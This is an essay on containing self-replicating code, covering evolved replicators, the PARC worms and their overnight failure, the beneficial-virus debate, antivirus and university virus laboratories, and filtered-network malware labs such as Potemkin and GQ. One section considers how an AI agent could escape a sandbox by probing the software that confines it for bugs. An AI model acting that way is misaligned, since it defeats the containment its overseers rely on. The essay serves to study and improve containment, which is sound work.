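Later experiments have produced self-replicators from random code, and brittleness turns out to be less of an obstacle than he thought. *Computational Life* (2024) describes runs that began with random characters and no ancestor program. The main experiment used 131,072 programs of 64 characters each, in a minimal language. The software paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, executed the result and separated the two again, so that either could overwrite the other. Within 16,000 rounds, self-replicators had taken over in 40% of the runs. They did so about as often with random mutation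 switched off, which suggests that they arose mainly from programs rewriting one another. Few can have been present at the start, because only 3 of 1,000 runs showed a takeover within 128 rounds.

The same work reports replicators in an emulated Z80, a processor used in many home computers of the 1980s, but none, despite considerable effort, in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) started from random 32-byte Z80 programs and obtained replicators that also solved mathematical problems. The pressure to compute made compact, robust replicators appear sooner.

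An instruction set therefore does not have to be designed for evolution to support it. Ray's argument still holds for the rest of the computer. He pointed out in *The Virtual Machine* that conventional computers crash when they execute garbage, don't flip bits at random, and don't remove old processes to make room for new ones. The Z80 experiments provided a much more favourable environment, in which every program regularly ran next to another that it could overwrite. A program that can copy itself over the next 32 bytes is still very far from one that can find another computer and log in.

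An experimenter who emulates a real processor loses the protection of a private instruction set, because any code that leaves the emulator is valid on the real chip. This hardly matters with the Z80, since few computers on the internet use one. If someone ran the same experiment with the instruction set of a current laptop or phone, only the emulator would keep the replicators from reaching billions of machines able to execute them.

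### Language models and AI agents

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar and colleagues gave a language model a short Redcode manual and had it write and modify Core War warriors, which the simulator scored. In each round the model had to produce a warrior that beat all the previous rounds' winners. Warriors from single rounds together beat or tied 283 of 294 human designs, although any one of them beat only about 28%. With more rounds the warriors became better all-rounders.

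Kumar and colleagues recommend Core War as a safe testbed because everything happens inside the simulator. The warriors run there, but the model that writes them runs outside it. The experiment is safe because the model's text goes to a Redcode simulator, but the same model could write a program for a real computer. Kumar and colleagues also suggest applying their algorithm to real security exploits and defences, where the output would have to work on real systems.

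An AI agent works in ordinary text and commands, which the computers around it are built to carry out. When an agent has a command line, a real operating system executes what it writes, because the agent would be useless otherwise. A sentence it puts in an email or a shared file may become an instruction to another agent that reads it, much as Lewart's ampersands became commands on the second mainframe. Like a Tierran organism, an agent's weights do nothing without special software to run them, but that software is free and widely available, and a capable agent can install it.

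A researcher could invent a private command language for an agent and connect the agent to a simulated network. This would contain the agent about as well as Core War contains a warrior, as long as all its output went to the simulator. But the test is meant to show whether the agent could copy itself to real computers, and this setup would reveal little about that. An agent that is good at the real task has to know real command languages, and it still knows them if some of its output reaches a program other than the simulator.

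The part of the method that carries over to AI agents is placing software they cannot change between each request and its effect. Tierra did this when it replaced a forbidden network address with a permitted one. Ray could rely on such software because his organisms changed blindly and had no means of studying it. An AI agent can read the documentation of the software that confines it, guess where the bugs are, and test each guess.

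## Building limits and a stop signal into the program

Tierra's reaper could cap the population because no organism could alter it. A replicator that runs directly on ordinary networked computers has no simulator around it, so its programmer has to build at least some of the limits into the replicator. John Shoch and Jon Hupp did this at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where their worms spread across more than 100 of their colleagues' computers. They published an account of a night when the limits failed.

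### How the PARC worms worked

The computers were Altos, early personal workstations on a local network. At night, many sat idle except for running a memory test. Shoch and Hupp (1982) wrote in *The "Worm" Programs* that they thought of these machines as one idle computer with 100 processors. A worm consisted of segments, each running on a different machine, and every segment carried a number specifying how many segments the worm should have. Useful programs ran on top of this mechanism. One displayed a cartoon on people's screens in the morning, another made wake-up calls by telephone, and a third computed the frames of an animation in parallel.

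Every segment kept a list of the others and regularly sent each of them a status report. If a segment sent no report for too long, the others treated it as dead, removed it from their lists and made one machine responsible for finding a replacement. In a worm of n segments, a full round of reports takes n(n − 1) messages, which is 12 for four segments but 9,900 for 100. Many of the worms had only three or four segments, enough to survive the loss of one machine.

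To replace a lost segment,

1. the responsible segment asks one machine after another whether it is idle;
2. the memory test on an idle machine answers yes;
3. the segment asks that machine to restart and load its next program over the network, from the segment;
4. the machine requests the program, and the segment sends a copy of the one it is running;
5. the copy runs some start-up code, which records details such as the number of its new host, and joins the worm.

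Nothing on the network could force an Alto to restart, so the worm had to send a request, and the program already running on the machine had to accept it. Users could also reclaim a machine from the worm at any time by restarting it. But the program that accepted the request was a memory test, and nobody asked the machine's usual user each time.

Shoch and Hupp knew they depended on those users' confidence. People sometimes left a disk spinning in an idle machine, and writing on it would have been "a profoundly antisocial act". They therefore left the disk driver, the code a program needs to read or write a disk, out of every worm. They could then assure users that a worm put a disk at no more risk than the memory test did, and they never found a worm trying to write on a local disk. Leaving out the driver did not protect the shared file servers, which a worm could still reach over the network.

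### The overnight failure

Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running one night to exercise the control mechanism. In the morning they found that dozens of machines had crashed. If someone restarted the memory test on one of them, the worm soon loaded its program there again and crashed the machine. The building was large, so they couldn't tell which machines still had running segments, and some machines were behind locked doors.

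The researchers had prepared for something like this, out of what they called an ill-formed but very real concern. A separate control program could send a special packet that would stop every running segment, whatever it was doing. They sent it, and all worm activity stopped, leaving about 100 crashed machines around the building. A crashed Alto was running nothing that could respond over the network, so somebody had to go to each one and restart it.

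Shoch and Hupp never established the cause, but they suspected that a copy of the worm had been corrupted while being sent between machines and could no longer start properly. If so, the worm may have been following its size limit all night. The surviving segments counted too few live segments and kept trying to add more, but each new machine crashed before it could respond, so the count never rose. The limit applied only to segments that responded, so it did not restrict how many machines the worm could crash while trying to add them. A second limit, on the number of attempts, might have stopped the worm after a few crashes.

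### How a worm could outgrow its limit

A worm could also grow too large even if no copy was corrupted, because a segment could not distinguish another segment that had stopped running from one whose messages were not arriving. Shoch and Hupp identified two ways this happened.

- *A one-way link.* Suppose that a worm has two segments, A and B, and that A's messages reach B but B's do not reach A. B receives its reports and takes the worm to be complete. A hears nothing, presumes that B is dead and recruits a third machine.
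- *A split network.* Suppose that the two segments are at opposite ends of a cable, with a repeater (a device that passes signals along) in the middle, and someone disconnects the repeater. Each segment presumes the other dead and finds a new partner on its own side. When the repeater comes back, there are two worms of two segments each.

By the same reasoning, a worm of n segments can grow to kn segments if the network splits into k parts with at least one segment in each. This complicates containment, because disconnecting cables is a natural response to an out-of-control worm. At PARC, disconnecting cables would have stopped the worm from crossing the cut, but could also have produced more segments on both sides.

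Changing how long a segment waited for a report did not solve the problem. Worms that waited too briefly replaced a segment after one lost packet and later had to remove the extra one. Others reacted so slowly to losses that they died out.

Shoch and Hupp had the segments exchange more information and check it more carefully. They also made a segment destroy itself if it kept having trouble receiving reports, on the assumption that it was the cause. With the one-way link, A would quit, B would replace it, and the worm would stay at two segments. On the split network, both segments might quit and the worm would die, which is the better failure if the aim is containment.

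Self-destruction can increase copying. The simplest PARC worm had a timer that ended each segment after a random interval, and the remaining segments then replaced it. Shoch and Hupp added the timer to cause this extra copying so they could test the recovery procedure.

### The worm watcher

Shoch and Hupp also wrote a separate program, the "worm watcher", which monitored the local network. If a worm grew beyond set limits, the watcher could automatically restrict its size or shut it down. It also logged changes in the state of individual segments, and they found this log invaluable for working out what had gone wrong with a worm and when.

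After the initial test period, the worms ran without trouble until someone deliberately stopped them. Some ran for weeks, and one ran for more than a month. Shoch and Hupp attributed this to their work on the control procedures as a whole, so it is unclear how much the watcher contributed or whether it ever had to intervene.

The virus researcher Vesselin Bontchev later wrote, in *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*, that worms left overnight often got out of control and that this forced the two researchers to stop. Their own paper mentions other unstable worms but describes only one such night, followed by the long successful runs.

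A copying error could damage the limits inside the worm but not the watcher, which was a separate program. The watcher might still have missed the overnight failure. Crashed machines send no reports, so it would have had to count the machines that the worm loaded. Shoch and Hupp did not say whether it counted those or only the machines that reported.

The stop packet came from outside the worm, but it worked only because the segments still running could receive and act on it. The corruption had apparently hit the start-up code and, by luck, spared the code that handled the packet. If it had hit the packet-handling code instead, Shoch and Hupp would have had to find the live segments one by one. The watcher had the same weakness if it used the same packet to shut worms down.

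Some remedies work even if the replicating program has no built-in way to stop. A person can restart the machine, or the idle machines can stop accepting new programs. An older example comes from the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. In the early 1970s, a program called Creeper moved between computers on the network, and one version sometimes copied itself. Another program, Reaper, travelled the network looking for copies of Creeper and logging them out.

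Two of the PARC limits seem to have held on the night the worm malfunctioned. The Altos' ability to refuse a restart was not part of the worm, so a corrupted worm could not remove it. Leaving out the disk driver was also a strong protection, because a random error can easily disable a rule against writing to disks but is very unlikely to produce a working driver. An AI agent, however, may be able to write the missing code itself, and a cap in its instructions is only a rule for it to follow. A built-in limit can also be wrong from the start, as the Morris worm's was in 1988.

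### The dispute over useful viruses

Shoch and Hupp had permission to use the machines and could walk to most of them. In the 1990s, security researchers argued about whether self-replicating programs could do useful work more widely. Fred Cohen thought they could. His main example was the maintenance virus, which spreads through a network doing chores such as deleting temporary files. In Alive's *Interview with Fred Cohen*, he said that such viruses do what people would otherwise do by hand, save labour by distributing themselves, and are otherwise like any other program. He also experimented with letting them evolve. Dibbell's *Viruses Are Good for You* (1995) describes a network in which clean-up programs randomly varied how they looked for unwanted files, and the least wasteful strategies survived.

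Cohen built limits into his maintenance viruses. As Bontchev described the design, a virus entered a machine only if it found a file with a particular name, which the administrator had put there as an invitation. Removing these files from the network would shut down all the copies. Each virus also recorded how much work it had done, and a built-in mechanism killed offspring that did too little work.

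Bontchev thought this was better than other attempts but still inadequate. The virus checked only the invitation's name, and because it was a simple script, an attacker could delete the check. It also did a job that each machine normally did for itself on a schedule, so the copying added load and risk for no gain.

Bontchev had asked the members of Virus-L, an online forum, for every reason they could think of to reject beneficial viruses. He sorted the answers into 12 objections. One way to see which of them concern control is to ask whether a perfectly reliable size limit and stop signal would answer them:

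| Objection | Kind | Would perfect control answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| The author cannot control where the virus spreads | Technical | Yes |
| The author cannot recall or repair every copy when a bug appears | Technical | Yes |
| Copies use up disk space, memory and processor time | Technical | Partly |
| Antivirus programs cannot tell good viruses from bad | Technical | No |
| Some programs stop working if a virus alters them | Technical | No |
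| An ordinary program could do the same job | Technical | No |
| The virus changes people's data without authorization | Ethical and legal | No |
| Altering a program may void copyright or support rights | Ethical and legal | No |
| Attackers can add harmful code to a good virus | Ethical and legal | No |
| Malicious virus writers gain an excuse | Ethical and legal | No |
| Users lose trust in their machines | Psychological | No |
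| The word "virus" already has a bad name | Psychological | No |

Bontchev's first two points are the strongest reply to Cohen's remark that a maintenance virus is like any other program. A virus carries its bugs to new machines, and its author then has to find every copy, whereas an ordinary program stays where someone installed it. What happened that night at PARC supports Bontchev, since the same fault in an ordinary Alto program would probably have crashed only one machine. In the interview, Cohen said little about this and attributed most ethical complaints to frustrated rivals whose research his results had affected.

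Spafford called true viruses inherently unethical because they run without the user's knowledge or agreement, and dangerous because experience had shown that nobody could recall them. Even benign ones did significant damage through bugs and unexpected interactions. Self-reproducing code, he wrote, is "easier to write than to control". He also thought that releasing a virus as an experiment was poor science because it had no controls and the subjects had not consented. But he thought that self-spreading software like liveware, a design by Harold Thimbleby and colleagues that announces itself and asks the user's permission, might prove valuable.

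Part of the dispute was over what "virus" meant. Cohen's broad definition covered the PARC worms, whereas Spafford used the word for code that spreads without permission. Bontchev considered this difference the main cause of the conflict. Consent remains an issue under either definition, as the later idea of a worm that repairs computers shows. Seltzer (2008), in *Good Worms Are a Bad Idea*, named Welchia as the most famous attempt, which broke into Windows machines through a security flaw in order to fix that flaw. Schneier (2008), in *Benevolent Worms*, argued that good software distribution gives users a choice and lets them uninstall, and that each feature makes a worm spread less well.

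Bontchev's own proposal was to make consent and control part of the distribution system. Having a virus ask before each infection would not do, because the question could interrupt something urgent, such as a program controlling life-critical equipment in a hospital. Instead, an administrator who wanted a virus would publish a request with a digital signature, a cryptographic proof of who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. The virus would have to prove its identity in the same way, and without a valid request it would not install itself. The check on arrival would also catch random corruption, so it might have prevented the PARC failure. (The PARC worms passed on their current data along with their code, so the signature could have covered only the parts that stayed the same.)

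He also wanted signatures on the message that told a virus to terminate itself, so that an attacker could not shut down a virus that a site had come to rely on. Shoch and Hupp described no such check on their stop packet. A research replicator may be safer without one, because a false stop order would usually only interrupt a run, while a copy would reject every genuine stop order if the key it uses to check signatures were corrupted.

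## Isolating machines, disks and samples in malware laboratories

Shoch and Hupp wrote their own worms, so they could include a stop signal. Antivirus researchers mostly study viruses that strangers wrote, often to do damage, so they have to rely almost entirely on containment outside the program, in the room, the machines, the disks and the rules for staff.

Abrams (1999), in *Giving the EICAR test file some teeth*, accepted that the bodies that review and certify antivirus products need live viruses, but thought nobody should use them where a safer method works as well. A company can check that its scanner is switched on with the EICAR test file, a harmless file that antivirus programs report as a virus, but a laboratory needs the live virus to work out what a new one does.

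### Antivirus laboratories in the 1990s

The laboratories of the time relied on physical isolation and controlled access. According to Svajcer's *Building a Malware Lab in the Age of Big Data*, each researcher usually had two computers. Researchers used one to study code without running it and to write signatures, the short patterns a scanner uses to recognise a virus. They let viruses run and replicate only on the other. The laboratory's shared computers only stored samples.

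To see how a virus copied itself, researchers offered it "goat" files, sacrificial programs whose contents they knew exactly. Vibert (2000), in *A Day in the Life of an Anti-Virus Lab*, explained that a few copies were enough for an ordinary virus, but a polymorphic one, which looks different after each infection, could require thousands. After each run the laboratory returned its test machines to a pristine state, so that one virus could not contaminate the test of the next. This improved the results as well as the safety, because a goat file carrying two viruses could yield a misleading signature. (It works only if the copy used for restoring is clean.)

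*The Internet Strikes Back*, a 1997 *New Scientist* article by Kleiner, describes IBM's virus isolation laboratory in Hawthorne, New York, as a small, cluttered room without windows. It held most of the 12,000 or so known viruses, and hundreds of infected floppy disks lay in piles and half-open drawers. A virus on a floppy does nothing until someone uses the disk, but infected disks look like clean ones, so someone could have carried a virus out of the laboratory by picking up the wrong disk.

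IBM's Jeffrey Kephart showed Kleiner a more careful way of moving samples. A computer that Kephart had deliberately infected detected that a file had changed, encrypted it and sent it to a second machine. An encrypted virus cannot run until someone decrypts it, so a mistake in transit would have done no harm. The second machine ran the virus inside a virtual computer, with decoy programs for it to infect, and sent back a signature and repair instructions. This took about a minute. IBM wanted customers' computers to submit samples this way over the internet, because about eight new viruses appeared every day and some now spread around the world in weeks, too fast for a laboratory that waited for floppy disks.

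The University of Hamburg's Virus Test Center had less money. Klaus Brunnstein, who converted his minicomputer laboratory into the centre in 1988, said in Virus Bulletin's *Research and Other Hobbies* (1996) that its university funding was "rather meagre". Vesselin Bontchev, the critic of useful viruses, looked after its collection. He said in Alive's *Interview with Vesselin Bontchev* that research on self-replicating code belonged in a strictly controlled environment, as biological experiments do.

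### The Calgary laboratory

In the autumn of 2003 the University of Calgary offered a course in which students wrote viruses. John Aycock taught it, and Ken Barker headed the computer science department. In *Creating a Secure Computer Virus Laboratory*, Aycock and Barker (2004) started with biohazard rules and added rules for electronic media. They argued that securing a laboratory requires attention to people, because no technical barrier can stop someone who is supposed to work inside it from working elsewhere.

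The laboratory was a brick-walled room with its own card lock, inside an area that already required a key card. An alarm alerted campus security if the door stayed open too long. The door stayed locked in a power failure, though people inside could always leave. The students' computers ran Linux, but students could start only one program on them, VMware, which simulates a PC. They wrote and ran their viruses on the simulated PC under another operating system, FreeBSD, while the server ran Solaris on a different type of processor. Aycock and Barker chose this mixture so that a virus that broke out of VMware would land on a system it was not written for. Few computers outside the laboratory ran FreeBSD, so the choice probably also limited how many machines an escaped virus could infect, though they did not mention this benefit.

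| Way out of the room | What blocked it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Staff disabled and unplugged every network port | Someone might tamper with the wiring |
| Disks and USB drives | No media could cross a line of bright tape on the floor, and the machines had only read-only CD drives | Staff could carry media across after decontaminating them |
| Wireless devices | Phones and laptops had to stay behind the line | Nothing jammed the signals |
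| Paper | Printouts went into a locked cabinet for shredding | A student might take one out by accident |
| Hard drives after the course | Staff wiped them to a police standard and cleared the printer's memory | The wiping might miss something |
| What students had learned | A legal agreement and classes in law and ethics | A student could write a virus at home |

The media rule became stricter during planning. *Univ. of Calgary Defends Decision to Offer Virus-Writing Course* (2003) summarised the university's first promise that no storage media would leave the room. Aycock and Barker had considered letting students bring in disks with material from the internet, as long as the disks stayed there. Reviewers objected, and the final rule kept all media out. A total ban is easier to enforce because bringing any disk into the room breaks it, even if nobody carries the disk out again.

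Reviewers also disliked the printouts, but Aycock and Barker kept them because students needed them for debugging. The reviewers had a point. In 1988 Bontchev wanted to examine a virus that two programmers had found, but they had already disinfected their only copy. After a long search he found a printed listing of an infected file in a waste bin, and he typed it back in byte by byte. (Nobody could do that with an AI model's weights.)

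Several of the rules relied on students watching one another. Students worked in pairs, and both had to enter their passwords to use a machine, so breaking the rules there required two people to agree. Everyone had to enter the room separately with their own card, which gave the university a log of who was there. Two cameras recorded the door and the server cabinet, but nobody watched the footage live, so the cameras could help an investigation and might deter someone, but could not stop a theft in progress. The rules also applied to staff, and Aycock left his own phone behind the line in view of the students.

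The students spent about the first tenth of the course on law and another tenth on ethics before they could enter the laboratory. They also had to sign an agreement written by the university's lawyers or transfer to another course. The protocol required every self-copying program to contain at least one mechanism to stop it from working outside the laboratory's machines or after December 2003. Aycock and Barker did not say whether anyone tested these mechanisms.

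Before the laboratory opened, Aycock checked it for ways to misuse the computers, because he had not set them up. He went through the settings of every machine and took apart two chosen at random. The university also told its caretakers not to clean the room.

The weak part was the plan for an escape, which consisted only of a forensic investigation that might have identified the person responsible but would not have stopped the virus from spreading. Aycock and Barker admitted that they could not be sure of reaching the right people at antivirus companies in time. They also had not measured how well the nontechnical safeguards worked.

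### The antivirus industry's objections

The antivirus industry had condemned the course months before it began. According to eWeek's *Virus writing course stirs controversy*, two groups of antivirus professionals said jointly that nobody needs to write a virus to understand how they work, and that there were already enough on the internet to dissect. Graham Cluley of the antivirus company Sophos told Times Higher Education that with 80,000 viruses in existence, the world did not need more breaking out of universities. Sophos's chief executive, Jan Hruska, said in IT World Canada that people who had written viruses need not apply for a job there. Aycock replied in Virus Bulletin's *School without thought* (2003) that computer professionals must also be able to write a virus in order to stop viruses.

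The laboratory addressed Cluley's worry about escapes fairly well. It did not address the objection that the exercise was unnecessary, for which the industry had good evidence, since Cluley's own colleagues had learned to stop viruses without writing any. Dissecting existing viruses would also have made an escape less harmful in one respect, because scanners already recognised many of them and would not have recognised a student's new one. But many captured viruses were built to spread on ordinary PCs, and some to destroy data, so an isolated room would still have been necessary.

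Not everyone was opposed. Abrams and Fred Cohen were among those who commented on the laboratory's design and rules. When Calgary later added a course on spam and spyware, EDUCAUSE's *University Offers Spam and Spyware Writing Course* reported a warmer response, and the head of one security company said he would rather hire an engineer who already knew how such things worked. Spam and spyware do not usually copy themselves, so the warmer response may be weak evidence of how the industry had come to see the virus course.

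### Exchanging samples

Laboratories need samples from one another, because a new virus may at first reach only one of them. In early December 1990, researchers, police and business representatives met in Hamburg to discuss guidelines for circulating malicious code. The following month, Virus Bulletin (1991) complained in an editorial that everyone claimed a right to receive viruses, but commercial rivals distrusted each other and some developers hoarded samples as property. The editorial proposed an independent agency to vet people who asked for viruses. Without one, it said, researchers would have to keep relying on "instinctive trust and distrust". It left open who would pay for the agency and where its authority would come from.

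Antivirus researchers continued to rely on trust, with some rules about whom to trust. On 10 December 1990 a small group founded CARO, the Computer Antivirus Research Organization. Skulason (1994), one of the founders, wrote in *CARO* that the group was an organisation of individuals, so members who changed jobs kept their membership and their old employers could not appoint replacements. Existing members voted on each candidate, and any member could veto. A candidate also needed a minimum share of votes in favour, and strangers generally failed because too many members abstained. CARO refused virus writers, anyone who distributed viruses without restriction, and people who only wanted to collect them.

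When members met, one brought a portable server and the others brought laptops and short cables. Each person uploaded new samples and downloaded everyone else's. Members kept their own collections and there was no central one, so the safety of a sample depended on the least careful person with a copy. Skulason mentioned no record of who took what, so a leak would have been hard to trace. Calgary, by comparison, kept good records of who had been in the room.

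More recently, *How to Share Malware Samples With Other Researchers* recommends sending the file inside an archive and including its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, so that the recipient can check that it arrived unaltered. Before sending the file, the sender should also confirm that they are allowed to share it and that the recipient is expecting a malicious file.

Harley, Myers and Willems (2010) wrote that testers outside the trusted circle of researchers had always found it difficult to get samples, and that researchers had traditionally directed strangers who asked for viruses to alternatives, especially the EICAR test file. They questioned whether the file suited every purpose it was recommended for. It can show that a scanner is running, but not how many real viruses the scanner would catch.

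### Publishing live code

The Hamburg centre opposed publishing the source code of viruses, because many people had used published code to write their own. As a compromise, Virus Bulletin's January 1991 issue explained in detail what a virus called Plastique did and printed a 16-byte pattern for recognising it. Readers could search their disks for the pattern, but could not rebuild the 2,900-byte virus from it.

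The usual argument for publishing virus code, that virus writers already have it and secrecy mainly hurts defenders, is stronger for some viruses than for others. *Computer Viruses: A Global Perspective* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) drew on six years of incident reports from several hundred thousand PCs, mostly in large companies. Fewer than 10% of the thousands of known viruses for DOS, the main PC operating system of the time, had turned up in a real incident. The rest were rarely seen outside antivirus collections. Publishing a whole collection would therefore have made thousands of rare viruses easy to get, while publishing a common one would have added little danger.

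The risk also falls as the computers a virus can run on disappear. The Brain virus, for example, declined once people started their PCs from hard disks instead of floppies. By 2016 the antivirus researcher Mikko Hyppönen could put DOS viruses on the Internet Archive for anyone to run in an emulator. R&D World's *A Night at the Malware Museum* (2016) reported more than 100,000 visitors within days.

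### Leaks from laboratories and infected commercial disks

Documented leaks from malware laboratories are scarce. Aycock and Barker reported only minor maintenance problems in the first term, none related to security, and neither Skulason nor Vibert described a virus escaping from a laboratory. This is weak evidence that leaks were rare. An antivirus company has good reason not to disclose a leak, and if the leaked virus was already common, nobody could tell the laboratory's copy from the others. Skulason did mention people who claimed to have obtained "the CARO collection". He answered that no such collection existed, but they could still have obtained a CARO member's collection.

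The IBM figures are somewhat better evidence. If collections had often leaked on a large scale, more of the rare viruses should have appeared in the monitored companies. But many of those viruses might not have spread far even after a leak, so smaller leaks could easily have gone unnoticed.

The evidence that software companies distributed viruses by accident is much firmer. Between 9 and 16 December 1991, the networking company Novell sent customers disks infected with Stoned-3, a minor variant of what was then the most common virus. CIAC's *Virus Inadvertently Distributed in Novell Network Support Encyclopedia Update* (1991), an advisory from the US Department of Energy's incident team, also reported that a few other vendors had made the same mistake before. It advised users to scan all new software, even if shrink-wrapped. In March 1992 Intel stopped shipping its LANSpool program after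 finding the Michelangelo virus in 839 packages. The company had been scanning for viruses, but its scanner could not detect the latest ones. Michelangelo had been known for about a year and was due to overwrite data on infected machines on 6 March.

Novell and Intel both released infected disks by accident. Laboratory staff keep an infected disk away from other computers because they know what is on it. The two companies did not know, so they copied the disks and posted them to customers as usual, spreading the infection. Customers had little reason to suspect a sealed package from a well-known company.

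A laboratory can make the same mistake if a virus gets onto a machine staff believe is clean. Labels and encryption do not help then, because staff apply them only to samples they know about. Calgary's tape line stopped every disk, so nobody had to know which ones were infected.

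## Giving live malware a filtered network connection

A virus that infects files doesn't need a network, so the University of Calgary could unplug every network port and its students' viruses still worked. A bot needs a connection because it takes its orders over the internet from a person called the botmaster, who may use thousands of infected machines together, as a botnet, to send spam or attack websites. *GQ* (Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues, 2011) describes the dilemma this creates for researchers. A fully isolated bot almost surely fails to work because it cannot fetch its orders, but a bot with an open connection carries them out against strangers.

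An open connection can also spoil the research. Other networks may notice the attacks and block the laboratory's addresses, and some malware changes its behaviour once its connections start to fail. Several groups therefore built laboratories in which malware could reach the internet only through a filter.

### Five ways to treat a connection

The filter sits on a gateway, the only link between the infected machines and the internet. It can treat each outgoing connection in one of five ways:

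| Treatment | What the gateway does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | Discards the connection | The malware may stop working |
| Redirect | Connects the malware to a decoy inside the laboratory | The malware may notice that the decoy behaves oddly |
| Rewrite | Changes the contents of messages before passing them on | Researchers must first understand the messages |
| Slow down | Limits how many connections get out, or how fast | Some attacks still get out |
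| Let through | Passes the connection on unchanged | Any harm falls on a stranger |

Suppose that an infected machine tries to fetch orders, send spam and infect a neighbour. If the gateway drops all three connections, nobody outside comes to harm, but the machine may never receive the order to send spam. A more selective gateway would treat them separately:

- *Fetching orders.* The gateway lets the request through if it matches a pattern that researchers have already seen this bot use. If the bot then asks for a further program, the gateway can rewrite the reply so that the file appears not to exist.
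- *Sending spam.* The gateway redirects the connection to a fake mail server, which accepts the messages and stores them for study.
- *Infecting a neighbour.* The gateway redirects the attack to a decoy machine. If the decoy starts attacking other machines in turn, the researchers know that the malware can spread.

Kreibich and colleagues published part of an activity report on a machine infected with the Grum spam bot. The gateway let through 682 connections to the bot's control server and redirected 144,997 attempts to send mail. The bot was therefore almost fully active, although fewer than one in 200 of these connections reached the internet.

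### Potemkin: answering a worm with decoys

Potemkin, built at the University of California, San Diego, was a honeyfarm, a large collection of machines that researchers put on the internet for attackers to break into. Vrable, Ma and colleagues (2005) reported in *Scalability, Fidelity, and Containment in the Potemkin Virtual Honeyfarm* that it covered about 65,000 internet addresses with ten servers. It needed so few servers because it created a virtual machine for an address only when traffic arrived there.

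Vrable and colleagues warned that a large honeyfarm could become an incubator for worms, or even speed their spread. They knew of no exact legal precedent, but thought that someone who left machines open on purpose, knew the risk and did nothing after a break-in might be liable for the damage.

Dropping all outgoing traffic would have made the honeyfarm nearly useless, since most attacks begin with an exchange of greetings that the target has to answer. Potemkin's gateway could instead apply three rules:

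1. A decoy may reply to an outside machine that has recently contacted it.
2. If a decoy needs to look up an internet address by name, a local server answers.
3. The gateway turns all other outgoing traffic back into the honeyfarm, where a new virtual machine takes on the address that the worm was trying to reach.

The third rule suits worms very well. A worm that carries all its own code needs no instructions from outside, only more machines to infect, and the honeyfarm could keep supplying them. The worm could have a high reproduction number inside the honeyfarm without infecting any machine outside it. The gateway also had to limit this spread, for example by capping the number of hops, because an epidemic among the decoys would otherwise have used up the servers' capacity.

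The first rule still allowed a decoy to infect an outside machine with a second worm. Suppose outside machines X and Y infect separate decoys with different worms, and the decoys then infect each other. The decoy that X infected now also carries Y's worm, and could pass it to X because the gateway still lets that decoy reply to X. Vrable and colleagues wrote that they had no right to give a machine another virus just because it already had one. They solved the problem by putting each infection in a separate "universe", a private copy of the internet's addresses, and turning traffic back only within that universe.

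This separation also prevented interactions between worms, which sometimes spread through openings left by other worms. Nimda, for instance, used a back door that an earlier worm, Code Red II, had left open. Researchers who wanted to see such interactions could let chosen infections share a universe.

Vrable and colleagues reported no leak, but their live trial was a weak test of the rules on outgoing traffic. In a representative ten minutes, the system created more than 2,100 virtual machines. The Slammer worm attacked some of them but could not infect them because they did not run the service it targeted. The researchers do not mention any worm that succeeded, and the system was still crashing and becoming overloaded.

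### GQ: a policy for each kind of malware

GQ also began as a honeyfarm, which Cui, Paxson and Weaver described in *GQ* (2006). It watched a quarter of a million internet addresses and caught 66 distinct worms in early 2006. The time from one infection to the next ranged from about four seconds to more than seven minutes. Kreibich and colleagues took this as a reason to run malware for long periods, since even malware known for speed may do nothing for the first few minutes.

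The original gateway had a nine-step policy for worms built into it. This became a problem when the researchers began studying bots, because each kind of bot needed different connections and any change to the policy meant taking the system down. They moved the decisions to a separate "containment server". The gateway got a decision from this server for each new connection and enforced it, so researchers could write a new policy without changing the enforcement code.

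For a new sample, they developed the policy in four steps:

1. Run the sample with no way out. The gateway redirects every connection to a "sink" server, which accepts anything but gives no meaningful reply.
2. Examine what the sample tried to do, and separate its requests for orders from its attacks.
3. Let out only the requests that seem safe, defined as narrowly as possible. The rule might allow web requests for one kind of page, but not web traffic in general, because the same bot could also attack websites.
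4. Run the sample again, and repeat until the bot can receive orders but its attacks stay inside.

A separate filter limited the rate of connections, both overall and to any one destination, whatever the policy allowed. This gave some protection against a mistake in the policy.

In June 2008, the researchers were running machines infected with Storm, a large botnet, that passed messages between the botmaster and other bots. Published accounts often said that bots in this role did no harm themselves. GQ let out only the traffic that carried orders, and the researchers were surprised to find file-transfer connections arriving at the sink. Someone was trying to use the bots to log in to web servers and plant malicious code in their pages. Blocking everything by default stopped these attacks, which a policy based on the published accounts would have let through.

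A year later, the researchers allowed a single test message to reach Google's mail server, because bots of the Waledac family stopped working unless they received that server's greeting. Soon afterwards, the laboratory's machines appeared on a widely used blocklist. The message contained no spam, but the bot had introduced itself with an unusual word, "wergvan", which Google recognised and reported to the blocklist's operators. The researchers had opened the connection themselves, so this was not an escape, but they had misjudged what it would reveal. They stopped allowing test messages.

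Other spam bots also checked the greeting, so the researchers improved the fake mail server instead. When a bot tried to contact a new mail server, the fake one connected to the real server, collected its greeting and passed it back. The bot received the greeting it expected, and nothing it sent left the laboratory. For some bots, the fake server then had to be made less strict, because it followed the official mail rules so closely that they never got as far as sending their messages.

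Kreibich and colleagues reported no harmful leak in six years and cited the rarity of blocklisting as evidence that their policies worked. That rarity is reasonable evidence about spam, which blocklists detect well, but weaker evidence about attacks that nobody traced to the laboratory. GQ had no automatic way to test whether a policy did what its author intended, and its designers assumed that malware could not break out of a virtual machine.

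The team behind Botlab, another laboratory for spam bots, was more pessimistic. They had blocked traffic to commonly attacked services and limited how fast and how long a bot could communicate. But according to Kreibich and colleagues, the Botlab team concluded that even a harmless-looking control message could cause bots elsewhere to do damage, and stopped analysing new samples. Kreibich and colleagues remained optimistic because most bots they studied still had control traffic that was easy to tell from attacks. That addresses the worry about attacks from the laboratory's own machines, but does less to address the Botlab team's concern about the effect of the control traffic itself.

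### DETER: a shared testbed without a way out

DETER was a shared facility with hundreds of machines that researchers could reserve for security experiments. Benzel, Braden and colleagues wrote in *Design, Deployment, and Use of the DETER Testbed* that it was meant for repeatable experiments, especially ones involving malicious code. The experimental machines had no direct route to the internet.

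Many groups used DETERLab at once, so containment involved more than keeping malware off the internet. DETERLab's *Risky Experiment Support* also lists the risks that malware might interfere with someone else's experiment, overwhelm the servers that ran the testbed, or come in from outside and infect the experimental machines. It counts an experiment as risky even if the experimenters wrote the malware themselves.

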